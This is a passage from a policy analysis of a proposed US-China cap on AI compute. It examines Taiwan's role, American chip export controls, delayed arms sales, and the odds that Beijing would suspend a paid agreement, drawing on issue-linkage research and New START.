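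The trade formula gives Taiwan more. In January 1990 Taipei applied to join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". The rules allowed this because a member need not be a state, only a territory with full autonomy over its external trade. Hong Kong had already joined on that basis while still a British colony. The members agreed informally that Beijing should enter first. The WTO approved China on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan the next day, and Taiwan became a member on 1 January 2002, three weeks after China. Taiwan usually appears there as "Chinese Taipei", but it has its own vote and can bring a case against China.

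A compute agreement could borrow this idea and define its members by what they control, for instance as territories that license their own chip exports. Taiwan would qualify without anyone having to say whether it was a country. Beijing would resist giving Taipei a vote, but it accepted one at the WTO, which it badly wanted to join.

Taiwan's experience at the World Health Assembly shows the risk of weaker formulas. Taiwan attended as an observer from 2009 to 2016 on annual invitations, and for nearly all of that time Taipei had a government that Beijing liked. The invitations stopped in 2017, the year after Tsai Ing-wen became president. Taiwan still has its WTO seat, which did not depend on an annual invitation. The nuclear inspections also continued after Pelosi's visit in August 2022. Beijing may have had no easy way to end the WTO seat or the inspections. It would have an easy way under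 a two-country cap, because the cap could not run without China.

Taipei would have demands of its own, because it would be opening its most valuable company to inspection for the sake of an agreement between two larger powers. Chen told reporters that Taiwan stood "in the middle of the whole AI revolution" and that almost every leader now understood this. A government that sees its position this way would probably ask to be included in the negotiations, and perhaps ask for weapons.

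### The right to development

In Lima in November 2024, Xi complained of one country depriving another of its right to development to stay ahead. A quota that China had signed would not fit that description well, because China would have chosen it and received compensation for it. The compensation would not settle the matter for good, because Chinese industry might outgrow 40 units within a few years, and a later leadership could describe the quota as something the Americans had forced on its predecessors.

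Some influential Chinese scientists already dislike the idea of slowing down. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He accepted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, but not on AI progress as a whole, which a compute cap would restrict. But Gao was responding to American executives, and nobody had offered China anything in return, so his remarks do not show what Beijing would accept in exchange for concessions.

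American chip controls fit Xi's complaint much better, since China never agreed to them. The rule of 16 November 2026 is a good test of how Beijing responds to them, because it was severe and came three days before Trump was due to meet Xi. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department was under pressure at home after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips.

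Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips have been renting time on them in data centres abroad. The new rule requires an American licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows it will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. According to National Law Review, the rule applies worldwide and covers chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such a customer. The threshold is the power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which also reports that data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The licences for Singapore and four other countries are a separate part of the rule, aimed at smuggling.

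A rule like this one could affect a lot of China's compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If rented compute counted towards China's 40 units in the example bargain, a third of them would be about 13 units. Washington could take much of that away with such a rule without breaking any limit in the cap. Beijing would see that as a cut to its quota.

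Two Chinese ministries protested against the rule on 17 November. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" that suppressed China's high-tech industries, and promised to take necessary measures. The commerce ministry went further, saying that if Washington insisted on going its own way, China would take countermeasures to protect its "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This wording is close to the definition of core interests, but neither ministry used that term or spoke of a red line, which left Beijing room to do nothing.

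China has retaliated very little so far. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November after greeting him at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. The two sides promised more cooperation on AI and drugs, according to the Chinese account that NDTV summarised. Their militaries also held maritime safety talks in Shanghai that week. On 24 November Beijing extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, where manufacturers use them in chips and weapons. The suspension now runs to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse, which would have affected American buyers because China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. Beijing kept its ban on selling these materials to the American military, which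 the suspension had never covered, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

Beijing had behaved differently in December 2024, when it announced the minerals ban the day after the Biden administration tightened chip controls. By November 2026 it had a trade truce to protect and a friendlier American president. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" in NDTV's account of the summit, since Chinese officials believed that divisions within his administration were behind the latest controls. Beijing could also see Trump lobbying for the return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang, who favored selling chips to China, had resigned over a scandal days before the rule came out. Xi also has a party congress in 2027, which gives him reason to want a quiet year.

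According to The Straits Times, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Beijing had refused the Biden administration's requests to separate disputes in this way over climate and nuclear weapons, but it can evidently do so when it would otherwise lose something. In early December, though, the rule was only about three weeks old. Much will depend on how strictly Washington enforces it, and the truce expires on 10 January.

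The status of the AI talks is harder to judge. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the September summit had promised another round in November, and the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides then settled on 27 November. In early December The Free Press Journal, relying on the South China Morning Post, described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. The two men in charge, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have met about AI in Shenzhen. Neither government is known to have announced a suspension, and the cause could be scheduling. But the nuclear talks had also gone quiet for months before Beijing blamed arms sales in July 2024, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that nothing is wrong.

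Chinese commentators had begun to apply the old climate argument to AI. Washington had left chip controls out of the incident alert system it proposed in September (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Four days before the November rule, the state newspaper China Daily complained in *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) that the United States was calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. The complaint had some force, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Commerce Department, and Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with Beijing.

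Chips and AI safety are much more closely related than Taiwan and methane, so Beijing could make a reasonable case for negotiating over them together. This link is close to what Haas calls a substantive one, although Washington does not accept it. A promise to keep Taiwan out of a compute agreement would therefore protect the agreement from only one kind of dispute.

### The $14 billion arms package

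Beijing has always been able to press Washington over arms sales to Taiwan without a compute cap, but a cap would change how much Washington stood to lose by making those sales. The closest example is the arms package that Trump has held back for most of 2026, while he and Xi extended their truce and met three times.

The arms package is worth $14 billion and would be the largest ever. It includes Patriot interceptor missiles, Nasams air defence systems, radar and an automated command system. Mint, citing the Financial Times, reported that the administration planned to notify Congress of it in February but delayed after Beijing objected. In May, after his summit with Xi in Beijing, Trump told Fox News that he was holding the weapons "in abeyance" and that they were a "very good negotiating chip". He was proposing to bargain over arms sales, although the Reagan administration had assured Taipei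 in 1982 that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing about them, and later administrations had repeated the assurance. Beijing was withholding its approval of Elbridge Colby's visit until Trump decided on the package.

The other explanation for the delay is that American forces need the weapons for the war with Iran. Chen said that Washington had to weigh "many factors", including the war in the Middle East, and that Taipei respected this. A shortage of interceptors may well explain some of the delay, but deliveries usually come years after a sale is approved. The 66 F-16s that Washington approved for Taiwan in 2019 were only just ready for delivery in late September 2026, so approving more Patriots now would not empty American stocks this winter. The package also contains radar and a command system as well as interceptors, and Trump himself called it a negotiating chip.

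In mid-November Trump had still not approved the $14 billion arms deal. Congress had, so only his decision remained, according to IANS's *Taiwan presses Trump on $14 billion arms deal* (2026). Chen said the timing was "very much up to" Trump, and thought approval could be just a matter of time and might come in smaller parcels. Chen did not expect the Democrats' midterm victory to affect the date.

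Taiwanese officials have been careful not to criticise Trump. In June their envoy in Washington, Alexander Yui, expected the arms sale to go ahead, according to *Taipei envoy sees US$14 billion arms package moving ahead under Trump* (Dang, 2026). In September he asked for the weapons as quickly as possible and argued that they would prevent a war. He also pointed out that neither government's list of results from the Washington summit mentioned Taiwan. Defence Minister Wellington Koo said the Americans had assured him that their policy had not changed, as ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reported. Taipei publicly describes the delay as temporary and the need as urgent, and it could hardly be harsher towards the one country that might defend it.

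People who think the delay was worthwhile can point to a fairly calm year between Washington and Beijing. Xi came to Washington in September, the two governments set up an AI dialogue, and commanders from both militaries met for the first time in two years. Ma Chun-wei of Tamkang University in Taiwan told the Associated Press in September that neither side wanted a break with two more summits due in 2026. He expected them to set Taiwan aside for a while but thought later arms sales were inevitable. On this view, Taiwan waits some months longer for weapons that would take years to arrive anyway, and the risk of war falls for everyone.

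Some of that calm would probably have come without the delay. Beijing kept the trade truce after the record $11.1 billion package of December 2025, which Washington announced in the ordinary way. The delay has not eased the pressure on Taiwan either, since Chinese forces still send aircraft and ships towards the island almost daily, according to ABC News. Beijing also now has evidence that objecting early works. Before 2026 it usually punished Washington after a sale. This year it objected in February, and the sale was delayed. It then made a visit conditional on the decision, and the sale was delayed again. Each time, an upcoming summit made it a bad moment to approve the sale.

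The evidence so far favours the view that the delay rewarded pressure. Trump could weaken that view by approving the whole package after the G20 summit in Miami. If Beijing then did no more than cancel a visit, the delay would look like a courtesy to Xi.

With a compute cap in force, Washington would have more to protect than a truce and a run of summits. Suppose the cap in the example bargain gave it a net gain of $1 billion a month. If Beijing threatened to suspend the cap over an arms package, Washington would do better to delay the package whenever it thought the delay would cost it less than $1 billion a month. Beijing might not have to threaten, since criticism was enough in February 2026.

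Washington could also offer Beijing the delay in arms sales. A president who struggled to get $2 billion a month in tariff cuts and funds through Congress might be tempted to offer postponed arms sales in place of some of that, because holding back a sale needs no vote. Taiwan has strong support in both parties, and the Taiwan Relations Act commits the United States to making arms available, but the $14 billion package had still not moved forward by mid-November. After bargaining with Taiwan's weapons, the same president would have to ask Taiwan's government to open TSMC's records to inspectors.

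## Would Beijing suspend a cap it was paid to accept?

The case for expecting a dispute over Taiwan to wreck a paid compute cap rests on five premises:

1. Crises over Taiwan will keep happening.
2. Beijing will answer some of them by suspending cooperation with Washington.
3. A compute cap would be among the things it suspends.
4. Paying China through trade and technology adds parts to the agreement that either government can suspend.
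5. When one part stops, the others soon stop too.

The record supports the claims about crises and suspensions fairly well, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that Beijing would suspend the cap, because hardly anything Beijing has suspended over Taiwan earned China money. The claims about payment matter even if Beijing would keep the cap, because Washington might stop paying.

### How often Beijing suspends something

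Taiwan will very likely keep causing crises. Washington approves weapons for the island almost every year, Trump has yet to decide on the $14 billion package, and Taiwanese voters choose their next president in January 2028. A cap that took effect in 2027 would probably face a dispute over one of these within a year or two.

Beijing suspends cooperation much less often than it protests. It suspended cooperation with the United States over Taiwan in 1992, 1995, 2008, 2010, 2022, 2024 and 2025–26, or seven times in 34 years. This count treats the two refusals of 2024 (the nuclear talks and a defence ministers' meeting) as one episode, and the two over Elbridge Colby's visit as another. It leaves out 2007, when Beijing briefly refused to let the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk into Hong Kong. The yearly rate, r, is therefore 7/34, or about 0.21, which is roughly one suspension every five years.

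If suspensions come at random but at a steady average rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. For a five-year cap, rT is 1.03 and the chance is 64 percent. The chance is 19 percent for a one-year cap and 87 percent for a ten-year cap.

This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only seven episodes. The 95 percent range for the true rate is 0.08 to 0.42 episodes a year, which puts the five-year chance between 34 and 88 percent. The count also depends on choices that some people would make differently. Counting every refusal separately, including that of the Kitty Hawk, gives ten episodes and a five-year chance of 77 percent. Leaving out 1995 and 2025–26, when Beijing only called off or held back visits, gives five episodes and 52 percent.

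The most doubtful assumption is that Beijing suspends cooperation at a steady rate. It suspended nothing of note over Taiwan in the twelve and a half years between the 2010 arms package and Pelosi's visit. In the four years and four months since the visit, it has done so twice more, and at that pace the chance of at least one suspension in five years would be about 90 percent. The record doesn't show which of these periods the years of a cap would resemble. In at least one of the seven episodes, Taiwan also looks like a pretext, because Beijing had let the nuclear talks lapse before it blamed arms sales. The rate therefore partly measures how often Beijing wanted to drop something anyway.

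Even if 64 percent is right, it is only the chance that Beijing suspends something. The chance that it suspends the cap depends on the share of episodes that would include the cap. If one in four did, the effective rate would be a quarter of 0.21 and the five-year chance would fall to 23 percent. The chance would be 40 percent if half did and 10 percent if one in ten did.

### What Beijing has been willing to lose

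The main objection to the pessimistic case is that this share may be close to zero. Beijing has mostly stopped talks, where it had little to lose, and kept the arrangements it profits from. In August 2022 it broke off cooperation on methane and fentanyl but left $690 billion of trade in place. The trade truce survived the record arms package of December 2025 and the quarrel over Colby's visit. These two cases are weak evidence by themselves, because a truce with a 50% chance of collapsing each time would survive both 25% of the time, but they fit a wider pattern.

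Zhang (2019) examined China's disputes in the South China Sea from 1990 to 2015 and called China a "cautious bully". The study used new data on the disputes, as well as interviews with Chinese officials and internal documents about the 2012 standoff with the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal, during which China banned Philippine bananas. Zhang found that China coerced other states infrequently. As it grew stronger, it relied less on its armed forces and more on milder tools, among which Zhang includes cancelling important meetings.

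Zhang (2023) argues in *The Cost-Balancing Theory* that Beijing weighs its need to show resolve against the economic cost of coercion, meaning how much China needs the other country's markets or supplies. On this account, China coerces when the need to show resolve is high and the cost is low, and holds back when the reverse is true. If both are high, it coerces only over the issues that matter most to it.

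The payments in the example bargain would raise the cost of coercion, because tariff cuts give China markets and chip licences give it supplies. But Beijing ranks Taiwan above all other issues, so the theory predicts that it would coerce despite the cost in a crisis serious enough to create a high need to show resolve. Zhang's *China's Gambit* (2023), which covers coercion over Taiwan as well as the sea disputes, describes China as selective about when, whom and how it coerces.

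In this theory the main benefit of coercion is a reputation for resolve. Beijing can also gain from the harm it does, as it did when Washington took the Chinese police's forensic institute off a trade blacklist to get drug cooperation back. Including that gain gives a simple decision rule. Beijing suspends an arrangement when

S + H > L

where S is what the signal is worth to Beijing, H is what it gains from the harm to Washington, mostly as leverage for later, and L is what China itself loses while the arrangement is suspended.

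For the climate talks in 2022, L was close to zero, because China could go on building solar farms without them. H was also modest, since the working group had produced nothing yet, but three days after Pelosi landed in Taipei, China valued the signal enough to suspend the talks anyway. China also gained very little from drug cooperation, but H was larger there, because more than 100,000 Americans a year were dying of overdoses and any American government would make some concession to get Chinese help again.

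The truce is the opposite case. Ending it would hurt American factories, but it would also bring back the old tariffs on Chinese goods, and Washington could add more. Since Beijing kept the truce in December 2025, it presumably judged that L was larger than S and H together, though nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows by how much.

The rule is weak because an analyst who cannot observe S or H can make them fit any outcome afterwards. It does at least imply that Beijing should not give up an arrangement that earns it a lot over a minor provocation. Beijing came fairly close to an exception after the Belgrade bombing, when it suspended its own talks on joining the WTO, but the bombing was far from minor and China lost only some months. The measures against Japan since November 2025 are harder to reconcile with the rule. In response to one answer in Japan's parliament, Beijing gave up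 Japanese seafood and some of its own exporters' sales. Those losses were small for an economy of China's size, but they show that Beijing will accept some economic loss to send a signal.

### What a suspended cap would cost China

In the example bargain China receives $2 billion a month, so it would lose $24 billion if the payments stopped for 12 months. No suspension over Taiwan has cost Beijing nearly that much. If the payments were China's only loss, suspending the cap over a Speaker's visit to Taipei would hardly be worth it.

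But China needed paying because the smaller quota cost it $1.5 billion a month, and it would get that money back if the suspension freed it from the quota. Its net loss would then be $500 million a month, or $6 billion over the year, a quarter of the headline figure.

China could not collect the saving at once, because it would need more chips and somewhere to put them. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). If China gained nothing for four months and then the full $1.5 billion a month, a year's suspension would cost it $12 billion.

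If the cap gives Washington a net gain of $1 billion a month, Washington would lose $12 billion over the same year. Beijing would gain less than Washington lost. If Beijing valued each dollar of harm at 25 cents, H would be $3 billion. The table shows how much the signal would then have to be worth for Beijing to do better by suspending.

| China's conduct during the 12 months | China's loss | The signal must be worth more than |
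|---|---|---|
| Stays within 40 units | $24 billion | $21 billion |
| Exceeds the quota after four months | $12 billion | $9 billion |
| Exceeds the quota at once | $6 billion | $3 billion |

The 25 cents is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. If Beijing valued the harm dollar for dollar, it would suspend in the middle case to send almost any signal, and in the last case it would suspend even without a dispute over Taiwan.

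Once China can use the extra compute, the cap is protected by the surplus, the amount by which the payments exceed the cost of the smaller quota. American negotiators nonetheless have an incentive to shrink that surplus. If they bargained the price down to $1.6 billion a month, they would save $4.8 billion a year and win praise at home. But China would then lose only $1.2 billion, net, from a year's suspension, which a government might well accept for the sake of a political gesture.

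Payments would discourage long suspensions more than short ones, because the lost money adds up each month while a signal is worth most on the day Beijing sends it. A one-month suspension would cost China at most $2 billion, which Beijing might consider worthwhile if it led Washington to postpone an arms sale. But Beijing would need to be confident that Washington would resume payments as soon as China asked, and Congress might oppose that after a suspension.

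China would lose more than money by suspending the cap. Finke, who assumes an agreement without large payments, expects great powers that sign an AI limit to comply mainly because breaking it would damage their reputations. Finke thinks that damage would matter more if they kept gaining from trade with other states. A leadership that really feared uncontrollable AI would have a stronger reason to comply, because a suspension could restart the race it feared.

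A government that feared the dangers the cap is meant to prevent would need little payment to accept it. The more Washington must offer, the more likely it is that Beijing sees the cap as a service to the United States and that its compliance depends on the money. But Beijing might fear those dangers and still hold out for payment, and Washington would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

### A visit and a blockade

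Payment protects the cap best in the kind of crisis that has caused most past suspensions. When a Speaker visits Taipei or Washington approves weapons for Taiwan, the payments continue unless Beijing interferes with the bargain, so suspending the cap would mean giving up the money. Beijing can instead call off a general's trip, sanction an arms maker or send ships around the island without losing $2 billion a month. It would probably still suspend something after a visit, but it would pick a channel that earned it nothing, most obviously the military talks. Of the shares considered above, one episode in ten looks more plausible than one in two for crises like these.

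Beijing would have more reason to suspend the cap during a blockade than after a visit. Suppose Chinese warships stopped vessels from reaching Taiwan's ports to make Taipei negotiate on Beijing's terms. The signal sent by suspending the cap would be worth far more to Beijing, and so would the harm, because both armed forces would want all the compute they could get. China would also lose less by suspending. Washington would almost certainly impose sanctions, and the $2 billion monthly payment would stop whatever Beijing did about its quota. The payment can restrain Beijing only as long as Beijing expects to keep receiving it. Without it, China would have nothing to offset the $1.5 billion a month that the quota costs.

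Zhang's theory gives the same answer by another route, since a blockade would combine the highest need for resolve with the most important issue.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that a direct military conflict between the United States and China, a step beyond a blockade, would make even basic diplomacy impossible, let alone talks on verifying AI limits. Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, adds that war could push both sides to build more advanced AI in the hope of a decisive military advantage. The paper classes a state's refusal to accept verification as reversible and a geopolitical rupture as difficult to reverse, which roughly matches the difference between a crisis over a visit and one over a blockade. However, Barnett is asking how governments could lose the chance to restrain AI at all, which is a separate problem from a dispute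 short of war interrupting an agreement already in force.

The frequency estimate is not useful for blockades, because China has not imposed one since the count began in 1992. The missile tests off Taiwan's ports in March 1996 came closest. A record of no blockades in 34 years is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent a year, again at the 95 percent level, which would mean a chance of roughly one in three over five years. The true rate is probably much lower, but the record alone is not enough to establish that.

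Many possible crises fall between a visit and a blockade. For instance, Chinese coastguard ships might start inspecting cargo bound for Taiwan and call it customs enforcement. Beijing might want to keep receiving the payments in such a crisis, but whether they continued would depend on Washington.

### If Washington stops paying first

If a president sent China $2 billion a month while its coastguard was boarding ships off Taiwan, opponents would say American money was helping to fund the coastguard. Parts of the payment would be easy to stop. The Commerce Department could withdraw chip licences without a vote. Congress could restore tariffs by law, and a joint fund would probably need congressional approval every year. If the fund's money sat in American banks, sanctions could also freeze it. In 2022, within days of the invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its allies froze about $300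 billion belonging to Russia's central bank.

Congress has held back benefits promised to China before. In 1985 the two governments signed an agreement to let American companies sell China nuclear reactors. Congress blocked the sales until a president certified that China was keeping its promises not to spread nuclear weapons, and it added further restrictions after the Tiananmen killings. President Clinton certified this in January 1998, more than 12 years after the signing.

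Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, argues that presidents can use their control of the agenda to link issues or keep them separate, and that divided government can give them openings to do so. On this view, a president who paid China only through measures he controlled could keep Congress from attaching conditions about Taiwan. The joint fund would be the weakest part, because Congress could reopen the whole bargain each time it voted on the money. But the same control would also let a president stop the payments quickly.

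Britain found it hard to pay even an ally in this way. *Linkage Diplomacy* (Davis 2008) studies the alliance between Britain and Japan from 1902 to 1923. Britain gave Japan favourable economic treatment to strengthen the alliance, but the two countries' industries competed, which made lopsided benefits difficult to grant. In the tariff negotiations, where business had more influence, the alliance became a means of forcing equal concessions. Davis argues that legislatures generally push governments toward equal concessions, and that ruling parties prefer to make side payments where their own key interests will not suffer. Congress would very likely push for equal concessions in a compute bargain too. Members from industrial states would resist the tariff cuts, and others would ask why China was not buying more soybeans in return. Members would also be readier to attach conditions to money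 for a rival than for an ally.

If Washington suspended the payments, China would start to exceed its quota of 40 units unless it expected a quick settlement. Staying within the quota without the payments would cost China $1.5 billion a month. If it waited a year for them to resume, it would lose $18 billion, and at a surplus of $500 million a month it would need three years of restored payments to recover that. The losses from a three-month wait would take nine months to recover. A president might still be tempted to suspend the payments, because that would save $2 billion a month and China might keep to the cap for a while. If China then exceeded its quota, it could say with some justification that Washington had broken the bargain.

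At least one nuclear agreement has collapsed after the promised benefits stopped. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, the United States and its partners supplied North Korea with 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. They stopped the oil in late 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea ordered the international inspectors out by the end of December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

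Iran was more patient. In 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and brought the sanctions back, citing, among other reasons, Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, neither of which the deal restricted. Iran stayed within the main limits for over a year and first exceeded the cap on its stock of enriched uranium in July 2019. Part of the delay was probably because European governments had stayed in the deal and were still promising Iran some benefits. In a deal between only two countries, there would be no other government to keep providing some of the benefits if one side withdrew.

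The Iranian case is particularly uncomfortable for American supporters of a compute cap because the United States, which was supplying the benefit, ended it partly over disputes outside the agreement. Americans fear that Beijing would do the same.

### Whether linked agreements last

Economists view linkage more favorably than diplomats do. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-known linkage proposals of their day came from countries trying to extend their power in one area to others. But they also described how linkage can leave both sides better off. Two governments that cannot agree on either of two issues separately may be able to trade a concession on one for a concession on the other.

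The example bargain is an exchange of this kind, and suspending it over Taiwan would be the power play that Tollison and Willett contrasted with such exchanges. The same link makes both possible. The neighbour who mows the drummer's lawn in return for quiet evenings can stop mowing when they argue about the fence. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, a study of environmental agreements, that early work on linkage stressed its extra transaction costs. A compute bargain would need trade officials, chip-licensing officials and fund managers as well as inspectors, and a dispute involving any of them could hold up the rest.

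The pessimists are right that attaching concessions to a cap gives the agreement more ways to fail, but how much risk they add depends on whether the parts fail together. Suppose the cap alone had a 5 percent chance of stopping in any year. If three concessions were attached, each with its own independent 5 percent risk, the chance that at least one of the four parts stopped in a year would be about 19 percent. If a quarrel over Taiwan were the only thing that could stop any of them, and it always stopped all four, the chance would stay at 5 percent. The true figure must lie in between, because a crisis over Taiwan would endanger several parts together, but tariffs and chip licences are also exposed to unrelated disputes, such as those over steel or smuggling.

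The loss of one benefit need not end the whole agreement. Suppose that the $2 billion a month consisted of $1 billion in tariff cuts, chip licences worth $600 million and $400 million from the joint fund. If Congress refused to renew the fund, China would still receive $1.6 billion against a cost of $1.5 billion, and would do better to stay. If the Commerce Department withdrew the licences, China would receive $1.4 billion and would do better to leave. The agreement can survive the loss of any part worth less than the $500 million surplus, though Beijing might walk out over a smaller loss out of pride, or Washington might cut off the remaining benefits in anger.

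A suspension would be most dangerous if it stopped verification. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on chips that could prove how their owners use them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI agreements that rely on verification alone. Members would understand that if one of them stopped complying, or stopped proving that it was complying, the others would retaliate, probably by giving up verification and compliance themselves. Aarne and Petrie warn that such an agreement could unravel suddenly and set off a rapid race to do whatever it had forbidden. They are describing a response to cheating, but a state that suspended inspections to protest over Taiwan would create the same uncertainty, because its partner would know why the inspections had stopped but not what was happening inside the data centres.

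However, some evidence suggests that linked agreements hold together better than others. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) examines alliances with buffer states, countries that lie between two rivals that are at war or have recently fought. Allies have strong reasons to abandon such a country, because defending it is dangerous and its neighbours are likely to invade. Poast chose these alliances as a hard case, since if adding trade terms to the treaty made allies keep their word there, it should help almost anywhere. Buffer states whose alliances included trade terms suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their partners than buffer states in other arrangements. They were also attacked, invaded and occupied less often.

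This supports paying China, because it concerns whether states kept their promises and not merely whether they signed them. The comparison is imperfect, because a buffer state was in danger from a third country, while a compute cap would be in danger from a quarrel between its own two members. States that already meant to stand by their allies may also have been readier to add trade deals, in which case the deals were a sign of commitment and did little to create it. And linking trade to an alliance helps only if governments value the trade. Before about 1860, when free-trade treaties were less popular in Europe, offers of trade seem if anything to have made alliances harder to agree on, though the cases are few.

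China plainly values access to American markets and chips, so the last of these doubts is the least serious. It is less clear whether China would trust Washington to keep supplying them. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, examined American negotiations with Japan and Europe over agriculture, where farmers usually defeat attempts to open markets. Linking agriculture to other issues helped overcome that resistance because it gave more people at home something to gain. The linkage worked better when an international institution backed it, making it harder for a government to separate the issues again.

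The United States and China have no such body covering both trade and AI. The same officials handle both subjects, so either government can easily link the two and just as easily separate them.

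## What an interruption would do to a cap in force

The climate working group that Beijing froze in August 2022 resumed work in late 2023. Emissions build up over decades, and 15 months without meetings gave neither country an advantage over the other. A compute cap would be harder to suspend and resume, because during a suspension either side could build what the cap forbids. The harm would depend on which part of the agreement stopped and for how long.

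### Four parts that can stop separately

Under a working cap, officials would meet to settle complaints and adjust the rules, inspectors would check what each side held, Washington would pay China, and both governments would stay within their quotas. Beijing could stop only the talks, which is roughly what it has done in most disputes over Taiwan, or it could stop other parts of the agreement too.

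If the talks stopped but the rest of the agreement continued, little would go wrong at first. But if inspectors could not account for 300 chips at a data centre, and the operator said they had burned out, officials would normally meet, look at the paperwork and settle the matter. Without meetings, Washington would remain suspicious about the 300 chips, and unresolved cases would accumulate. The rules would also go out of date. Algorithms are becoming about three times as efficient each year, so after a 15-month gap the same quota could train models that would have needed almost four times as much compute when the talks stopped.

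If Washington stopped the payments, the limit would probably end soon afterward, though China might wait a while before abandoning it, as Iran did after 2018.

Without inspections, both governments might continue to observe the limit, but each would have to plan for the possibility that the other's data centres were adding computing capacity beyond it. The precautions each took would give the other the same worry.

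The limit itself is the hardest part to restore, because some of what a country does without it cannot be undone. Barnett notes that once a state has trained a dangerous model, it may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Training such a model may take 10,000 chips or more, but a handful of chips can run it. Inspectors who returned after a year could count every chip in China and still not know what the chips had produced during their absence.

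### New START without inspections

New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, is the closest thing to a test of these distinctions. It allowed each country 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides inspected each other's bases and, over 15 years, exchanged more than 25,000 notices about the movement and status of their weapons, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026).

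Inspections stopped almost three years before Russia suspended the treaty. Both governments paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When Washington tried to resume them in August 2022, Moscow refused, four days after Beijing had announced its eight countermeasures over Pelosi's visit. On 21 February 2023, about a year into the war in Ukraine, Russia announced it was suspending the treaty. A week later it stopped sending data and notices, and it refused to meet in the commission that handled disputes. But it promised to keep to the ceilings if the Americans did, according to CISAC's *Conversation on high ceilings*.

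Washington called Russia's suspension legally invalid and responded in steps, which the U.S. State Department lists in *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). In March 2023 it withheld its own twice-yearly data. In June it stopped most notices, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and stopped sharing data from missile test flights. It told Moscow about these measures in advance and offered to reverse them. It continued to warn Russia before missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement required, and stayed within the treaty's limits.

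So talks and verification both stopped, the limits stayed in force, and there were no payments to lose. This lasted almost three years, and the two governments apparently kept mostly to the limits. Russia's last declared total, in September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association. In mid-2023 the State Department saw no significant activity above the limits but warned that its confidence "will diminish over time", as quoted in Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. For 2024 it could no longer certify that Russia was complying. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the department had high confidence that Russia had made no large breach. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number of warheads for part of the year, but did not consider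 this a threat to American security.

The two governments had already used the five-year extension that the treaty allowed, so it was due to expire on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Russia proposed that both keep the main limits for another year. Washington did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. When the treaty lapsed, President Trump called it a badly negotiated deal that Russia was "grossly" violating and said he wanted a better one. Moscow said neither side was bound any longer. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed in Shenzhen that a nuclear war should never be fought (Renshaw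 and Hunnicutt, 2026, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*), but they agreed on no new limits.

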